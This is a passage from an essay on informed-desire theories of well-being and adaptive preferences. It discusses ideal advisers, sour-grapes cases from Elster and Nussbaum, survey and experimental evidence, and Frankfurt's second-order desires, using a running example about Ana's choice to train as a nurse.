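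Another problem for the parliament is that if people can't judge some lives without living them, no member can compare their own life with all the others. crazy88 and the co-author accept that this might be fatal to a definition of a person's good. But they were assessing Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for finding out what an advanced AI should do, and a method of finding out can be useful without being perfect. They say they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew how their own parliament had voted. Similarly, an imperfect method can help an adviser to Ana who treats her preferences as evidence of what is good for her. Sobel's objections about voices and amnesiacs are mainly a problem for philosophers who say that the ideal adviser's verdict is what *makes* something good.

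His remaining objection is harder to dismiss. Having known far better lives, the adviser might look at the actual person and decide that she would be better off dead. Sobel allows that death is sometimes best for someone, but he worries that the adviser would reach this verdict by comparing her life with those better ones. We might similarly despair of our own future after an accident that caused severe mental damage, even though the life left to us might be decent. The parliament doesn't obviously help, since its members may all share this attitude.

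We might answer that the adviser is making a mistake. People often judge an outcome by how far it falls short of what they are used to, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. An adviser free of errors shouldn't do that. But this reply assumes we already know that the ordinary life is worth living, or at least that contrast is a bad way to judge it. We were supposed to use full information to reach that verdict, and in this case the information may be distorting it.

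### How the facts are put

Brandt wanted the person to represent the facts vividly, but Velleman objected that the same fact can be represented as a sentence, a statistic or a picture, and that these can affect people very differently. If a description of an operation leaves a patient calm but a film of it makes him refuse, requiring that he have all the facts doesn't settle whether he would want the operation.

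In the disease problem described earlier, the two wordings give the same information, yet most people prefer the certain outcome under one and the gamble under the other. A fully informed person would know both descriptions, but we still wouldn't know which would influence them more, or whether their choice would depend on which came to mind last.

One reply is to choose the representation that best conveys what the option would be like. The film may be accurate about the blood and still mislead the patient, who will be unconscious throughout. He needs a good idea of the recovery. This approach works for options that are mainly experiences, but it helps much less with the disease problem, where nobody is being asked what anything would feel like. In that case, an adviser can do little more than give both descriptions and see whether the person settles on an answer.

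### Whether the adviser speaks for the person

Suppose that an ideal adviser is possible after all and tells Ana to train as a nurse. Rosati asks why Ana should care. Rosati thinks whatever is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and an ideal adviser's wishes may not. Norlin illustrates this with a woman who annoys her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel. If the woman herself has no empathy, her adviser may move her no more than an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate would move someone who hates it.

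Rosati isn't sure how far this argument goes. According to Shemmer, she allows that we can give the adviser authority as long as the advice addresses the concerns that made us want a better-informed view. Ana wants to know whether training would be worth the risk, so she has reason to listen to an adviser who answers that question, but she may have no reason to listen to one who tells her to stop caring about money and take up poetry.

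Rosati further objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, although people also have ideals about what kind of person to be. The tactless friend might wish she were kinder. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals can be counted among her motivations. That would give her empathetic adviser more authority over her, but it wouldn't help with someone who is content to be tactless.

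Shemmer finds a different weakness in Railton's test, which asks what the adviser would want the actual person to want. One person can want things for another for all sorts of reasons. When John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his wish reflects his own goals, not what is good for the neighbour. An adviser who wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self might just be cruel. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means trying to promote someone's well-being, which is what the theory was meant to define.

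To solve this, Shemmer requires the adviser's advice to be reasonable and, at least in principle, justifiable to the person. If the person couldn't follow the justification, someone they have good reason to trust should be able to. He considers an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who then wants the actual person to convert too. This wish shouldn't count, because the actual person has no good reason to convert, even after learning of it. Shemmer thinks his is the only coherent reading of Railton's theory, but that it clashes with ordinary intuitions about well-being. He concludes that we must give up either those intuitions or the theory.

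The circularity is a serious problem for a definition of well-being, but less so for a human adviser, who can be benevolent without having defined well-being, as most parents and doctors are. But an adviser does need goodwill, so knowing more about Ana's options doesn't by itself qualify anyone to speak for her.

Zhuang presents a recent version of the worry about authority. David is miserable in a foreign country and is thinking of turning on the radio, which has only boring news. There is a music festival near his flat. Would his ideal adviser want him to go? If nobody else can tell, the theory rests on unexplained personal desires. If we predict the answer from David's present love of music, his good depends on his current state of mind, and the theory can't account for people who have never heard music and would adore it. If we predict it from the love of music he *would* have once fully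 informed, it is unclear what good that does David, who may feel nothing for music now.

The last possibility covers two cases. Sobel points out that if he would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it suits him even if he doesn't want it yet. If David would enjoy the festival once he got there, it suits him in the same way. If he would enjoy it only after years of musical training that he will never have, it doesn't, and Zhuang is right that the adviser's enthusiasm is of no use to him. A practical adviser should therefore ask whether the actual person would come to like the option by trying it, rather than whether someone with the adviser's education would like it.

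Loeb (1995) suspects that full-information theories survive these objections because they seem to satisfy two strong intuitions at once. Roughly, these are that what is good for me should be able to move me, and that I can be mistaken about what it is. Loeb argues that no single theory can satisfy both. The example of the tactless friend shows how they conflict, because the more her adviser understands, the less the two of them have in common. Sobel would answer that the connection to motivation needs only to be possible, meaning that the actual person's own motives would respond if she understood her options better.

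Loeb also makes more practical objections. Learning everything relevant to a single choice could take several lifetimes. We could require only what science has established so far, as Brandt did, but then what is good for a person would depend on the date. Smoking would have been good for a contented smoker until researchers discovered that it causes cancer. This is an absurd account of what was good for him, though it accurately describes the advice his doctor could reasonably have given him.

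### Why correct the attitudes that create value?

All of this assumes that there is a reason to improve people's desires before consulting them. David Enoch questioned that assumption in his 2005 article *Why Idealize?* He was criticizing subjectivism, the view that things are good for people *because* people want them. Sobel's 2009 article is largely a reply to him.

Enoch compares desires with a watch. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be right, and there would be no point in checking. Subjectivists think value does depend on desires in this way, so it is unclear why they insist on improving the desires. Enoch suspects they do it to get plausible answers. Actual desires give bad results, as with the drug and the doomed marriage, so subjectivists adjust the desires until the results look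 right. But judging the results presupposes some independent idea of what is good for people.

He grants that subjectivists can avoid the objection if they offer their theory as a revision of our ordinary ideas about value rather than a description of them. Sobel observes that many of them do this. Sobel also doubts that anyone would choose full information to get the answers they wanted, since one of the most common complaints about the theory is that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want.

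Sobel's main reply is that the correction does have an independent fact to get right, but that fact is about what the option is like, not how valuable it is. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she imagines it. The actual marriage would be different, and in a sense she doesn't want it. Her desire needs correcting because the marriage she wants isn't one she can have.

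He compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. We might vary the order of the flavours, have the person cleanse their palate between them and make sure they are equally hungry each time. These precautions ensure that the person is responding to the ice cream and not to something else, such as toothpaste they used an hour ago, and we can take them without knowing which flavour should win.

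This is a good reply, but it justifies less than full information. *On the limits of idealized values* lists some corrections that philosophers have proposed to a person's actual attitudes, including all relevant information, vivid imagination, the removal of biases, and long reflection or bargaining between different points of view. Sobel's argument supports giving the person an accurate picture of the option, including what it would be like to live with it, but doesn't obviously support making them cleverer or having them debate for a thousand years. Sobel says that a correction loses this justification if it can't guarantee an accurate forecast. He notes that Bernard Williams asked only for the removal of false beliefs, and David Lewis only for accurate imagination.

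Some subjectivists avoid the problem by sticking to actual desires. Donald Hubin counts only the things people already want for their own sake, and uses information to find the best means to them. If someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. This handles many of the same cases, but Sobel points out that Enoch would similarly ask Hubin why those desires should count and not the others.

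Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel himself had written one of the most influential attacks on full-information theories. In 2009 he still thought that they faced serious objections, including his own about first kisses, and that he hadn't answered them all. He nevertheless considered informed-desire accounts of well-being the most plausible on offer.

### Asking people who already know

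Nobody can consult an ideal adviser, but people often consult someone like them who knows more. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and Sobel says that only "a genuinely weird person" would avoid asking because the desires they would form on hearing the answer seemed alien to them. Social scientists have used the same idea to estimate what populations would want if they were better informed.

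In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), the political scientist Scott Althaus used American election surveys to estimate what opinions people would hold if they were better informed. The surveys measured both people's opinions and their knowledge of politics. Althaus estimated how opinions varied with knowledge among people of the same background. He then predicted what each respondent would have said with the same background but the highest level of knowledge.

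In an invented example of the method, a pollster asks whether a town that is half renters and half homeowners should build a tram line.

| | Share who are well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 20% | 70% | 40% | 46% |
| Homeowners | 60% | 30% | 40% | 34% |

Forty percent of the town supports the tram. Counting only the well-informed people also gives 40%, but three-quarters of them are homeowners. Althaus's method gives every renter the opinions of well-informed renters and every homeowner the opinions of well-informed homeowners, which puts support at 50%.

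That figure is right only if well-informed renters differ from other renters in nothing but their information. But some renters may have read about the plan because they already liked trams. If that explained the whole 30-point gap, informing the other renters would leave their support at 40%. A pollster can compare people of the same age, income and education, but those who follow politics may still care about different things from those who don't, and interviewing more people wouldn't solve this.

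An experiment can separate the effect of information from differences in values, at least for single facts. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens gave some survey respondents, chosen at random, a fact about a policy issue, such as whether the crime rate was rising or falling or how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. Random selection should have made their values similar to those of the respondents who weren't given the fact. The facts significantly influenced people's views about the policies, so at least some of the difference between informed and uninformed opinion comes from information.

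Gilens also found that measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture the effect of these specific facts. The effect was largest among the people who knew *most* about politics in general. This is a problem for Althaus's method, which treats the top scorers as the informed public. Many of them didn't know the crime figures either, and changed their minds when they heard them. A simulation that gives everybody the top scorers' opinions therefore also reproduces the effects of their ignorance. But the experiments gave respondents only one fact, which is far less than full information, and some may have taken it as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

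*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), by the economist Bart Bronnenberg and his colleagues, used American households' purchase records and the shoppers' occupations to see who paid extra for national brands of headache remedy when a store brand with the same active ingredient was available. The average shopper chose the national brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists. If information explains the whole difference, an average shopper who knew what pharmacists know would choose the national brand about two-thirds less often.

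Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in more than their knowledge. They tend to earn more, though that should make them more willing to pay for a brand. They might also be unusually careful with money or unusually unimpressed by advertising. The researchers' other results make it less likely that these differences fully explain what pharmacists buy. For staples such as salt and sugar, national brands' share of spending was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people who weren't chefs, so experts in a different trade also skip the brands of products they understand. When the researchers extended the analysis to 50 categories of health product and 241 of food and drink, they concluded that misinformation explained a sizeable part of the premium people pay for branded health products, but much less for most food and drink. If experts were just thrifty, we would expect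 the pattern to depend less on the product.

Still, the pharmacist may be like the filmgoer who already knows the session times. A shopper who can't tell whether the cheap tablets are safe may sensibly pay more for a brand she trusts, while a pharmacist doesn't need that reassurance. If the shopper copied the pharmacist's purchases without knowing the reason for them, she might save money but keep doubting that the tablets work. She would do better to ask the pharmacist, who can tell her that both kinds contain the same drug, and then decide whether she still wants the brand.

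## Recognising preferences shaped by limited options

A pharmacist could tell the shopper who pays extra for branded tablets the fact she is missing, but it is harder to help people who have stopped wanting things because they couldn't get them. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach a bunch of grapes and walks away saying that they were sour anyway. The philosopher Jon Elster, who introduced the term "adaptive preference", discusses this fox in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983.

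Elster was criticising the version of utilitarianism that judges a society by how far people get what they want. If grapes were being shared out, a utilitarian would see no loss in leaving out the fox, because the fox thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was already sure he wouldn't get any. Elster concluded that the fox's preferences can hardly justify leaving him out.

Public bodies can easily use people's preferences to justify the limits that shaped them. Suppose a council has never run an evening bus to a village. It surveys the villagers, learns that few of them care about the theatre in town, and gives this as its reason for not running a bus. The survey may be accurate, but it can't justify the council's decision if the villagers lost interest because there was no bus.

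A preference can be useful to the person who has it and still be a bad basis for deciding what that person should get. Elster's chapter opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends with the question of whether the fox's response was better than complaining. Perhaps it was, because he was going to stay hungry either way, and it spared him from being miserable about the grapes as well.

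### Giving something up on purpose

Elster objected to only some kinds of adaptation. He described the fox's change of mind as a "blind psychic process" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*). Without the fox's knowledge, it spares him the discomfort of wanting something he can't have. Elster contrasted it with character planning, in which people set out to change their own wants. Someone who will never be able to afford a yacht might decide to stop reading sailing magazines and take up hiking. Elster thought people could become freer this way, by learning to embrace what they can't avoid.

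S.-C. Kolm draws the same contrast in another of the chapter's opening quotations. He says the fox would be a good Buddhist if it hadn't stopped wanting the grapes by fooling itself about them.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, thinks Elster never properly explained why it matters whether the fox knows what he is doing. Colburn's answer is that blind adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of the real explanation for the preference. If the fox noticed that he calls the grapes sour only because he can't reach them, he could hardly go on believing they were sour. So he hasn't decided for himself what to want. The hiker, by contrast, can know why he gave up on yachts and still prefer hiking.

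Many cases fall between the two. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, mentions people who tell themselves to grow up, or who burn their old photographs after a break-up. They have a fair idea of what they are doing, though they haven't adopted a programme of self-improvement. Breakey thinks most adaptation like this can count as autonomous. He names it after the Hellenistic Stoics and Epicureans, who held that wanting things one is unlikely to get is an obstacle to happiness. Even Martha Nussbaum, one of the best-known critics of adaptive preferences, agrees that people are better off for giving up their childhood wish to fly.

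Deliberate adaptation can still be harmful. Colburn cites David Zimmerman's worry about people who have lost most of their options and consciously get rid of the wants that make them unhappy. Suppose a man imprisoned for a crime he didn't commit trains himself not to want visitors. He knows what he is doing and why, but it would be outrageous to use his contentment as a reason for cancelling visiting hours. Elster's argument about the grapes seems to apply to deliberate adaptation as well. In both cases, people stopped wanting something because they couldn't have it, so their not wanting it can't justify withholding it.

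### Small mercies

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry less about people who, like the fox with the grapes, wanted something and gave up on it than about people who grew up with so little that they may never have wanted more. In a passage quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by Ingrid Robeyns, Sen says that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still score high on happiness after learning to have "realistic" desires and "take pleasure in small mercies". He and Nussbaum therefore prefer to judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be.

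Sen's best-known evidence is a 1944 health survey of an area near Calcutta, taken a year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so they were unlikely to be so much healthier than the widowers. Sen took the gap as a sign that the widows had come to accept their poor health as normal.

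This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. The widows may have felt as ill as the widowers but thought it improper or pointless to say so. They may have compared themselves with other widows, who were also in bad health. And a woman who calls her health good because she has never known better may still want medicine as much as anyone. The survey is better evidence that self-reported health can mislead than that deprivation changes what people want.

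The gap wasn't permanent either. In India's National Sample Survey of 2004, illness was 13% more common among older widows than among older widowers. Sen may still have read the earlier figures correctly, since the later survey covered different people in a very different India, and women who expect more from life may report more illness.

Robeyns discusses more recent evidence from Britain, where Tania Burchardt studied people born in 1970 and found that their aspirations varied with their social and economic background. Among 16-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. Burchardt argues that when disadvantage affects choices this systematically, it is an injustice. That seems right, but the figures can't show whether poorer teenagers had stopped wanting an education or had guessed, perhaps correctly, that it would do less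 for people like them.

In development studies, David Clark concluded that the evidence gives only limited support to claims about adaptation and is sometimes hard to interpret. Robeyns accepts this but still thinks adaptation is real. Both views are reasonable, because most of the evidence shows what deprived people say or choose, and people who haven't adapted can say and choose the same things.

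### Choosing among bad options

Nussbaum's description of Jayamma, an Indian woman who carries bricks at a kiln, illustrates this difficulty. The kiln pays women less than men for heavier work and gives them no chance of promotion. In Nussbaum's account, Jayamma doesn't protest or waste energy getting upset, because she knows nothing will change. Nussbaum thought she seemed to lack any sense of herself as a person with rights that someone could violate.

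Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks that Jayamma is being sensible. Baber supposes that Jayamma would most like a better job but, if she has to stay at the kiln, would rather be calm than furious. Since she has good reason to think that no better job is available, she stays and keeps calm. On this account, she still prefers a good job to a bad one. Baber adds that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what rights she believed she had.

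Another woman Nussbaum describes, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Baber argues that she preferred beatings to living on the street and thought these were her only options. But when she left him, her family took her back, contrary to custom. On this reading, Vasanti, like Ana, had misjudged her prospects, and her values didn't need correcting.

Baber's argument depends on the idea that to prefer something is to be disposed to choose it if one has all the relevant information, whether or not one longs for it. Baber, who is on a diet, no longer craves cheese and walks past it in the supermarket, but would choose it over vegetables if it weren't fattening. Similarly, the fox stopped yearning for the grapes, but he was always disposed to jump if they came within reach, so his preference never changed.

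For contrast, Baber describes the 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm that gave Stockholm syndrome its name. One hostage begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and said years later that in such a situation "all your values, the morals you have, change in some way." Baber thinks real changes of preference like this are rare among poor women in developing countries, who usually take better options when they believe they can get them.

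This seems right about Vasanti, but less obviously right about a group of women in Andhra Pradesh, in south-east India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Nussbaum reports that they apparently felt no anger about this until a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, after which they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. Baber says that they had always preferred clean water and had now learned that they might get it. They probably had always preferred it, but they may also have come to think that the government owed it to them, and that looks more like a change in values than new information about what they could get.

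Baber's broad idea of information makes changes in preference hard to identify. In Nigeria, the share of women who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Baber suggests that many of the women had only been reporting the local rules, and answered differently once they learned that people elsewhere live by other rules. That may be true of some of them. But if learning about another moral code counts as information, nearly any change in preference can be explained as the result of being better informed, and Baber's claim that preferences rarely change becomes very hard to test.

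Even so, outsiders who think they see adaptation have good reason to be careful. Robeyns lists three mistakes that Serene Khader warns against. An observer can mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, overlook a trade-off the person is making, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of Muslim women in India who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. The women say these practices severely limit their education and movement, but also give them a higher standing than other Muslim women. Someone who heard only about the veils might conclude that the women had never thought about the costs.

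An interviewer can avoid some of these mistakes by asking what people would choose if they had better options. Jayamma may say yes when asked whether she is content, because she has decided not to be angry. Asking whether she would take the men's wage if the kiln offered it will show what she prefers.

### Testing for a suspect preference

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether an adaptive preference is a bad guide to what someone wants. The tests are based on how the preference arose, what it is a preference for, what the person thinks of it, or what happens when the missing option becomes available. The table shows how these tests apply to the fox, Jayamma and an invented woman who became deaf at 30 and says at 40 that she is happy and wouldn't want a cure.

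| Question | The fox | Jayamma | The deaf woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the preference form without the person's knowledge? | Yes | Probably not | Hard to know |
| Does it conflict with basic well-being? | Only if he is starving | Only if she would refuse a better job | Disputed |
| Would the person reject it after thinking about it? | Probably | Nobody has asked her | Apparently not |
| Would it disappear if the option opened up? | Yes | Probably | Perhaps not |

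Elster and Colburn judge a preference by how it arose. This test counts against the fox's preference but may not count against Jayamma's, because she seems to know exactly why she doesn't get upset, although the thoughts Nussbaum gives her are in Nussbaum's words. One difficulty with the test is that a bad history can produce a good preference. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis, hoping to get rich from her talent. As an adult, she is free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing because of how she came to love it would wrong her again.

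Nussbaum and Khader look at what the preference is for. Nussbaum is suspicious when injustice, ignorance or unthinking habit leads people not to want something on her list of central human capabilities. Robeyns quotes Khader's more exact definition, which has three criteria: the preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and we don't think it would have formed in good conditions.

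By this definition, the fox who turns down a snack isn't showing an adaptive preference, but La Fontaine's fox, who is almost dying of hunger, might be. Jayamma's case depends on which options we compare. If she prefers the kiln to having no wages, someone who had grown up in comfort would share that preference, so the third condition isn't met. If she preferred the kiln to a better job, her preference might well meet all three conditions, but nothing Nussbaum reports shows that she has that preference. Anyone using the definition should therefore first say which two options the person is ranking.

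Judging a preference by its content is harder when people disagree about what a good life needs. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they wouldn't choose to be cured, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this dismissal assumes disability makes a life worse, which their testimony gives us reason to doubt. She also warns that the same reasoning would discredit too many people. A gay man in a hostile society may have a harder life than his straight neighbours and still be glad that he is gay, and few people would now call that a deformed preference.

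Barnes's objection is strong, but it doesn't show that disabled people never adapt. The deaf woman may have learned that deafness is much less bad than she expected, in which case she knows something that hearing people don't. She may also have lowered her standards, or stopped thinking about music because it hurt. We can't tell which from her happiness alone. But she has been both hearing and deaf, so her opinion should count for more than that of someone who has only imagined being deaf. Neither a person born deaf nor most of the people who pity them can make that comparison.

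Donald Bruckner, as Breakey quotes him, holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Amy would endorse her love of tennis, and the deaf woman endorses her way of life. The fox would probably have to admit that he doesn't know what the grapes taste like. Jayamma might endorse staying calm but reject the wages, and asking her only whether she approves of her life would not reveal this.

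The danger is that people may approve of wanting little for the same reasons that they came to want little. Breakey describes people who have learned, through constant attacks on their self-esteem or through moral teaching, that their own wishes don't count. If such a woman examined her preference for serving others, she might endorse it wholeheartedly. (How much reflection could correct this is a problem for theories of endorsement in general.)

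The last test is whether the preference changes when the option becomes available. Breakey thinks that some adaptation is only a habit of dwelling on the faults of whatever one can't have. If the lost lover or the missed promotion becomes available, people easily admit that they wanted it all along. Likewise, the fox jumps for the grapes and Vasanti leaves her husband when they get the chance. Such a quick reversal is good evidence that the old preference was a poor guide to what they wanted.

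We learn much less if a preference stays the same once the person has the new option. The Stockholm hostages didn't take the chance to escape, but it would be strange to conclude from this that their loyalty to the robbers was sound. A person who has gone without something for 40 years may have adapted too thoroughly to change in a week. The deaf woman may refuse a cure because she likes her life, or because an operation and relearning how to hear would be exhausting. She might accept one only because she is tired of other people's prejudices. The test also needs someone to provide the option, and people often disagree about whether to provide it.

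### How people react to failure

Psychologists have tested whether people behave like the fox. Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, ran six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the US. In five of the six, participants took a practice round of a cognitive test and received false feedback. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, half heard that they were in the bottom 20% and half that they were in the top 20%. They then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would be to score in the top 10% on the real test.

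People who thought they had done badly on a test expected less happiness from a top score than the other participants did. The researchers then gave everybody a top score, and both groups were equally happy. Those with bad feedback had also said that the test had little to do with who they were or how well they would do in life, but they stopped saying this once they had done well. The researchers think that people play down a goal to protect their opinion of themselves.

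The basic finding looks fairly solid, since Sjåstad and colleagues found it repeatedly, including in two preregistered replications. It is less certain what the finding shows about people's values. People who expect to fail and then get a top score may be happy partly because they are surprised. If so, those who got bad feedback may really have cared less about the test, with surprise making up the difference in their happiness. The finding also may not generalise from a few minutes' disappointment about a test to a career that has seemed impossible for years.

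People who were highly motivated to achieve were the main exception. They still thought a top score would make them happy, and they were right. In an interview for NHH's *Why do we give up so easily?*, Sjåstad said that playing down a goal is useful only if the goal really is out of reach, because it then frees people to pursue something else.

People may also come to like what they expect to get. In *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons* (2002), Kay, Jiminez and Jost surveyed 288 people before the 2000 US presidential election and varied how likely a win for Bush or Gore seemed. They also asked 203 students about tuition fee rises and cuts that seemed more or less likely. When people were strongly involved in the issue, they rated an outcome as more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if it was unwelcome.

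Involvement encouraged adaptation in this study, while motivation prevented it in Sjåstad's, which is a little puzzling. One possible reason is that keeping a goal in mind makes more sense for people who can still do something about it. A motivated person can try harder on the next test, but a single voter or student can do very little about an election or the level of fees.

People may sometimes adapt their preferences without first failing to get what they want. In *The Fox and the Grapes*, Gross, Woelbert and Strobel (2015) asked people how much they would pay for snacks, and had some of them wear heavy wristbands that would have made reaching for the food harder. People offered significantly less when wearing the wristbands, even though nobody had to reach for anything. Wounded pride doesn't seem to explain this effect. The researchers suggest that the effort of getting something may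 affect how much we value it, as it would for an animal looking for food.

The usual explanation for sour grapes is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs, wishes and actions conflict. *Sour grapes and sweet victories* objects that earlier studies hadn't tried to separate the effects of choosing something, working for it and failing to get it. In its experiment, people chose whether to work for a reward and sometimes failed because the work was too hard, so the researchers could measure each effect separately.

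Recent tests have also weakened some of the evidence for dissonance. Many researchers had believed that choosing something makes a person value it more. *Does choice change preferences* reports a large preregistered online experiment in which people chose between lotteries for real money, and it found no support for this. After another failed replication, *When replication fails* (2024) raised serious doubts about a classic type of dissonance experiment, in which researchers get people to argue for something they don't believe and then check whether their opinions change. Neither test involved unreachable goals, so the fox's behaviour may be real even if the standard explanation for it is wrong.

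### When Ana knows the odds

If Ana's value for qualifying has dropped from 100 to 50 because the course seemed out of reach for so long, learning her true 70% chance won't change her choice, since training is still worth only 35 to her and her present job is worth 40. What would help depends on how she arrived at 50. She may be wrong about how much she would enjoy being a nurse, as the people in Sjåstad's experiments were wrong about how much they would enjoy success. A few weeks on a ward could correct that belief, and raising her value above about 57 would be enough to favour training. Or she may habitually think of night shifts whenever someone mentions nursing, in which case it may help to ask her what she used to like about it. Or she may have calmly let go of nursing and come to care more about other things, in which case 50 might be an accurate report of what qualifying would now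 be worth to her.

Her value for her present job may have adapted too. If the job was worth only 30 to her until she decided she was stuck with it, an adviser who corrected only that figure would find training ahead by 35 to 30, even with qualifying still valued at 50. People may come to value what they were left with more, as well as valuing what they couldn't have less, so an adviser needs to check for both.

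If Ana really has changed what she cares about, a fully informed version of her might give the same answer. The philosopher Anita Superson argued in 2005 that this is a general weakness of full-information tests. Feminist philosophers speak of "deformed desires" when oppressed people come to want what oppresses them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a successful, popular college student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a great deal of time and money trying to change her hair and body. She could still want that look after learning exactly what every treatment costs and how little it does.

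Superson's solution is to require that the imagined person also appreciate her own equal worth. This would probably work for the student, who might care less about her looks if she thought better of herself. But it tells the person something about how to value herself, which goes beyond correcting mistakes about her options. An adviser can defend that as morally right, and it is hard to object to in the student's case, but the adviser can't also claim to have added only facts. The requirement also wouldn't obviously help Ana, who can think well of herself and still have lost interest in nursing.

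Some philosophers think the idea of an adaptive preference is a distraction. Everyone adjusts their preferences to what is possible, and mostly we are glad of it. When an adapted preference does seem to be a bad guide, there is some further reason, such as a false belief, harmful content, or the fact that the person would reject it on reflection. We could object to that problem directly and stop asking whether the preference was adaptive.

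This is mostly good advice for an adviser. Finding out that Ana's 50 is adaptive doesn't make 100 the right figure, since people also lose interest in careers that were open to them all along, but it still helps the adviser know what to look for. If Ana's opinion of nursing fell when the course was out of reach, it may rise again when she can afford it, and a survey of her present wishes wouldn't predict that. Whether a preference is adaptive also matters for Elster's original question, which was about justice. If the government closed every nursing course near Ana's home and she then lost interest in nursing, her indifference would be a poor reason for keeping them closed, even if she were now quite happy where she is.

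Khader's advice for people who work with deprived groups would also suit Ana's adviser. According to Robeyns, the advice is that someone who suspects adaptation should first talk with the people concerned to find out how the preference affects their basic flourishing. If the suspicion still seems justified, they should look together for a way to change things. The adviser could ask Ana when she stopped wanting to be a nurse and what else was happening then, and could help her arrange a short ward placement before the next course begins. If she then says that qualifying would be worth 60 to her, she has a reason to train. If she still says 50, the adviser should seriously consider that her interests may simply have changed.

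## Testing whether people stand by their choices on reflection

If Ana spends a few weeks on a ward and still says that qualifying as a nurse would be worth only 50 to her, her adviser can ask what she thinks of that figure. She might consider her reasons for losing interest and how the loss came about, and approve of it. Philosophers call this reflective endorsement, and Bruckner's test for adaptive preferences relies on it. The judgment comes from a real person, whereas an ideal adviser is hypothetical. Economists have also run experiments based on this idea, in which people review choices they have just made and may change them.

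### Desires about desires

In a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him, while the other is glad of it and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to move you to act. He thought the unwilling addict acts under a force other than his own, whereas the willing addict has made the craving his own. Their drug use alone wouldn't reveal this difference, but treatment would give only the unwilling addict what he wants.

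Frankfurt's test covers only what the person approves of now. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman added the condition that the person would not have resisted the way the desire developed if they had paid attention to it while thinking reasonably clearly, without self-deception or influences that prevent reflection. This condition is too strict for Amy, the tennis player, who would surely have resisted her parents' pressure but now loves the game. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asked instead whether the person would reject the desire itself, knowing its history, and Amy passes this test.

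Suppose Ana remembers that she began to dislike nursing during the year her father kept telling her she wasn't clever enough for it. She might say that she no longer trusts her dislike of nursing. Or she might say that her father was wrong, but she has since come to like her present job. Her preference fails Christman's later test only in the first case.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the person really wants. Ana may wish she were more ambitious, but she may also wish she cared less about ambition. If we need a third desire to settle which wish is really hers, we will need a fourth to settle whether the third is hers. Watson preferred to ask what people judge to be good, which needn't be what they desire most.

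Frankfurt later replied by comparing reflection to checking a sum. Someone who gets the same total twice could keep checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary, because they have good reason to expect the same total a third time. This reply seems fair for practical purposes, and it suggests that a tester should ask more than once. It is less convincing as an account of what makes a desire someone's own, since a person can make the same mistake every time they add.

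Another objection is that someone can manipulate the endorsement along with the desire. In Alfred Mele's 1995 example, Beth is an easy-going philosopher whose dean wishes she were as industrious as her colleague Ann. The dean hires people to brainwash Beth in secret, and she wakes up with Ann's values. She now devotes her life to her work and thoroughly approves of doing so. Frankfurt was willing to say that such a person's desires are her own, because he thought their history didn't matter, but most people find that hard to accept.

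Christman can reply that we should tell Beth what happened. If she is horrified and wants her old life back, her new devotion fails his test. If the brainwashers also made her incapable of minding, she fails his requirement that nothing prevent her from reflecting. But somebody then has to say which influences spoil reflection and which merely shape it, as any upbringing does. The test deals with brainwashing better than it deals with parents. (Approval that a change in the person has itself produced is a harder problem, and it doesn't need a brainwasher.)

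### Savage corrects himself

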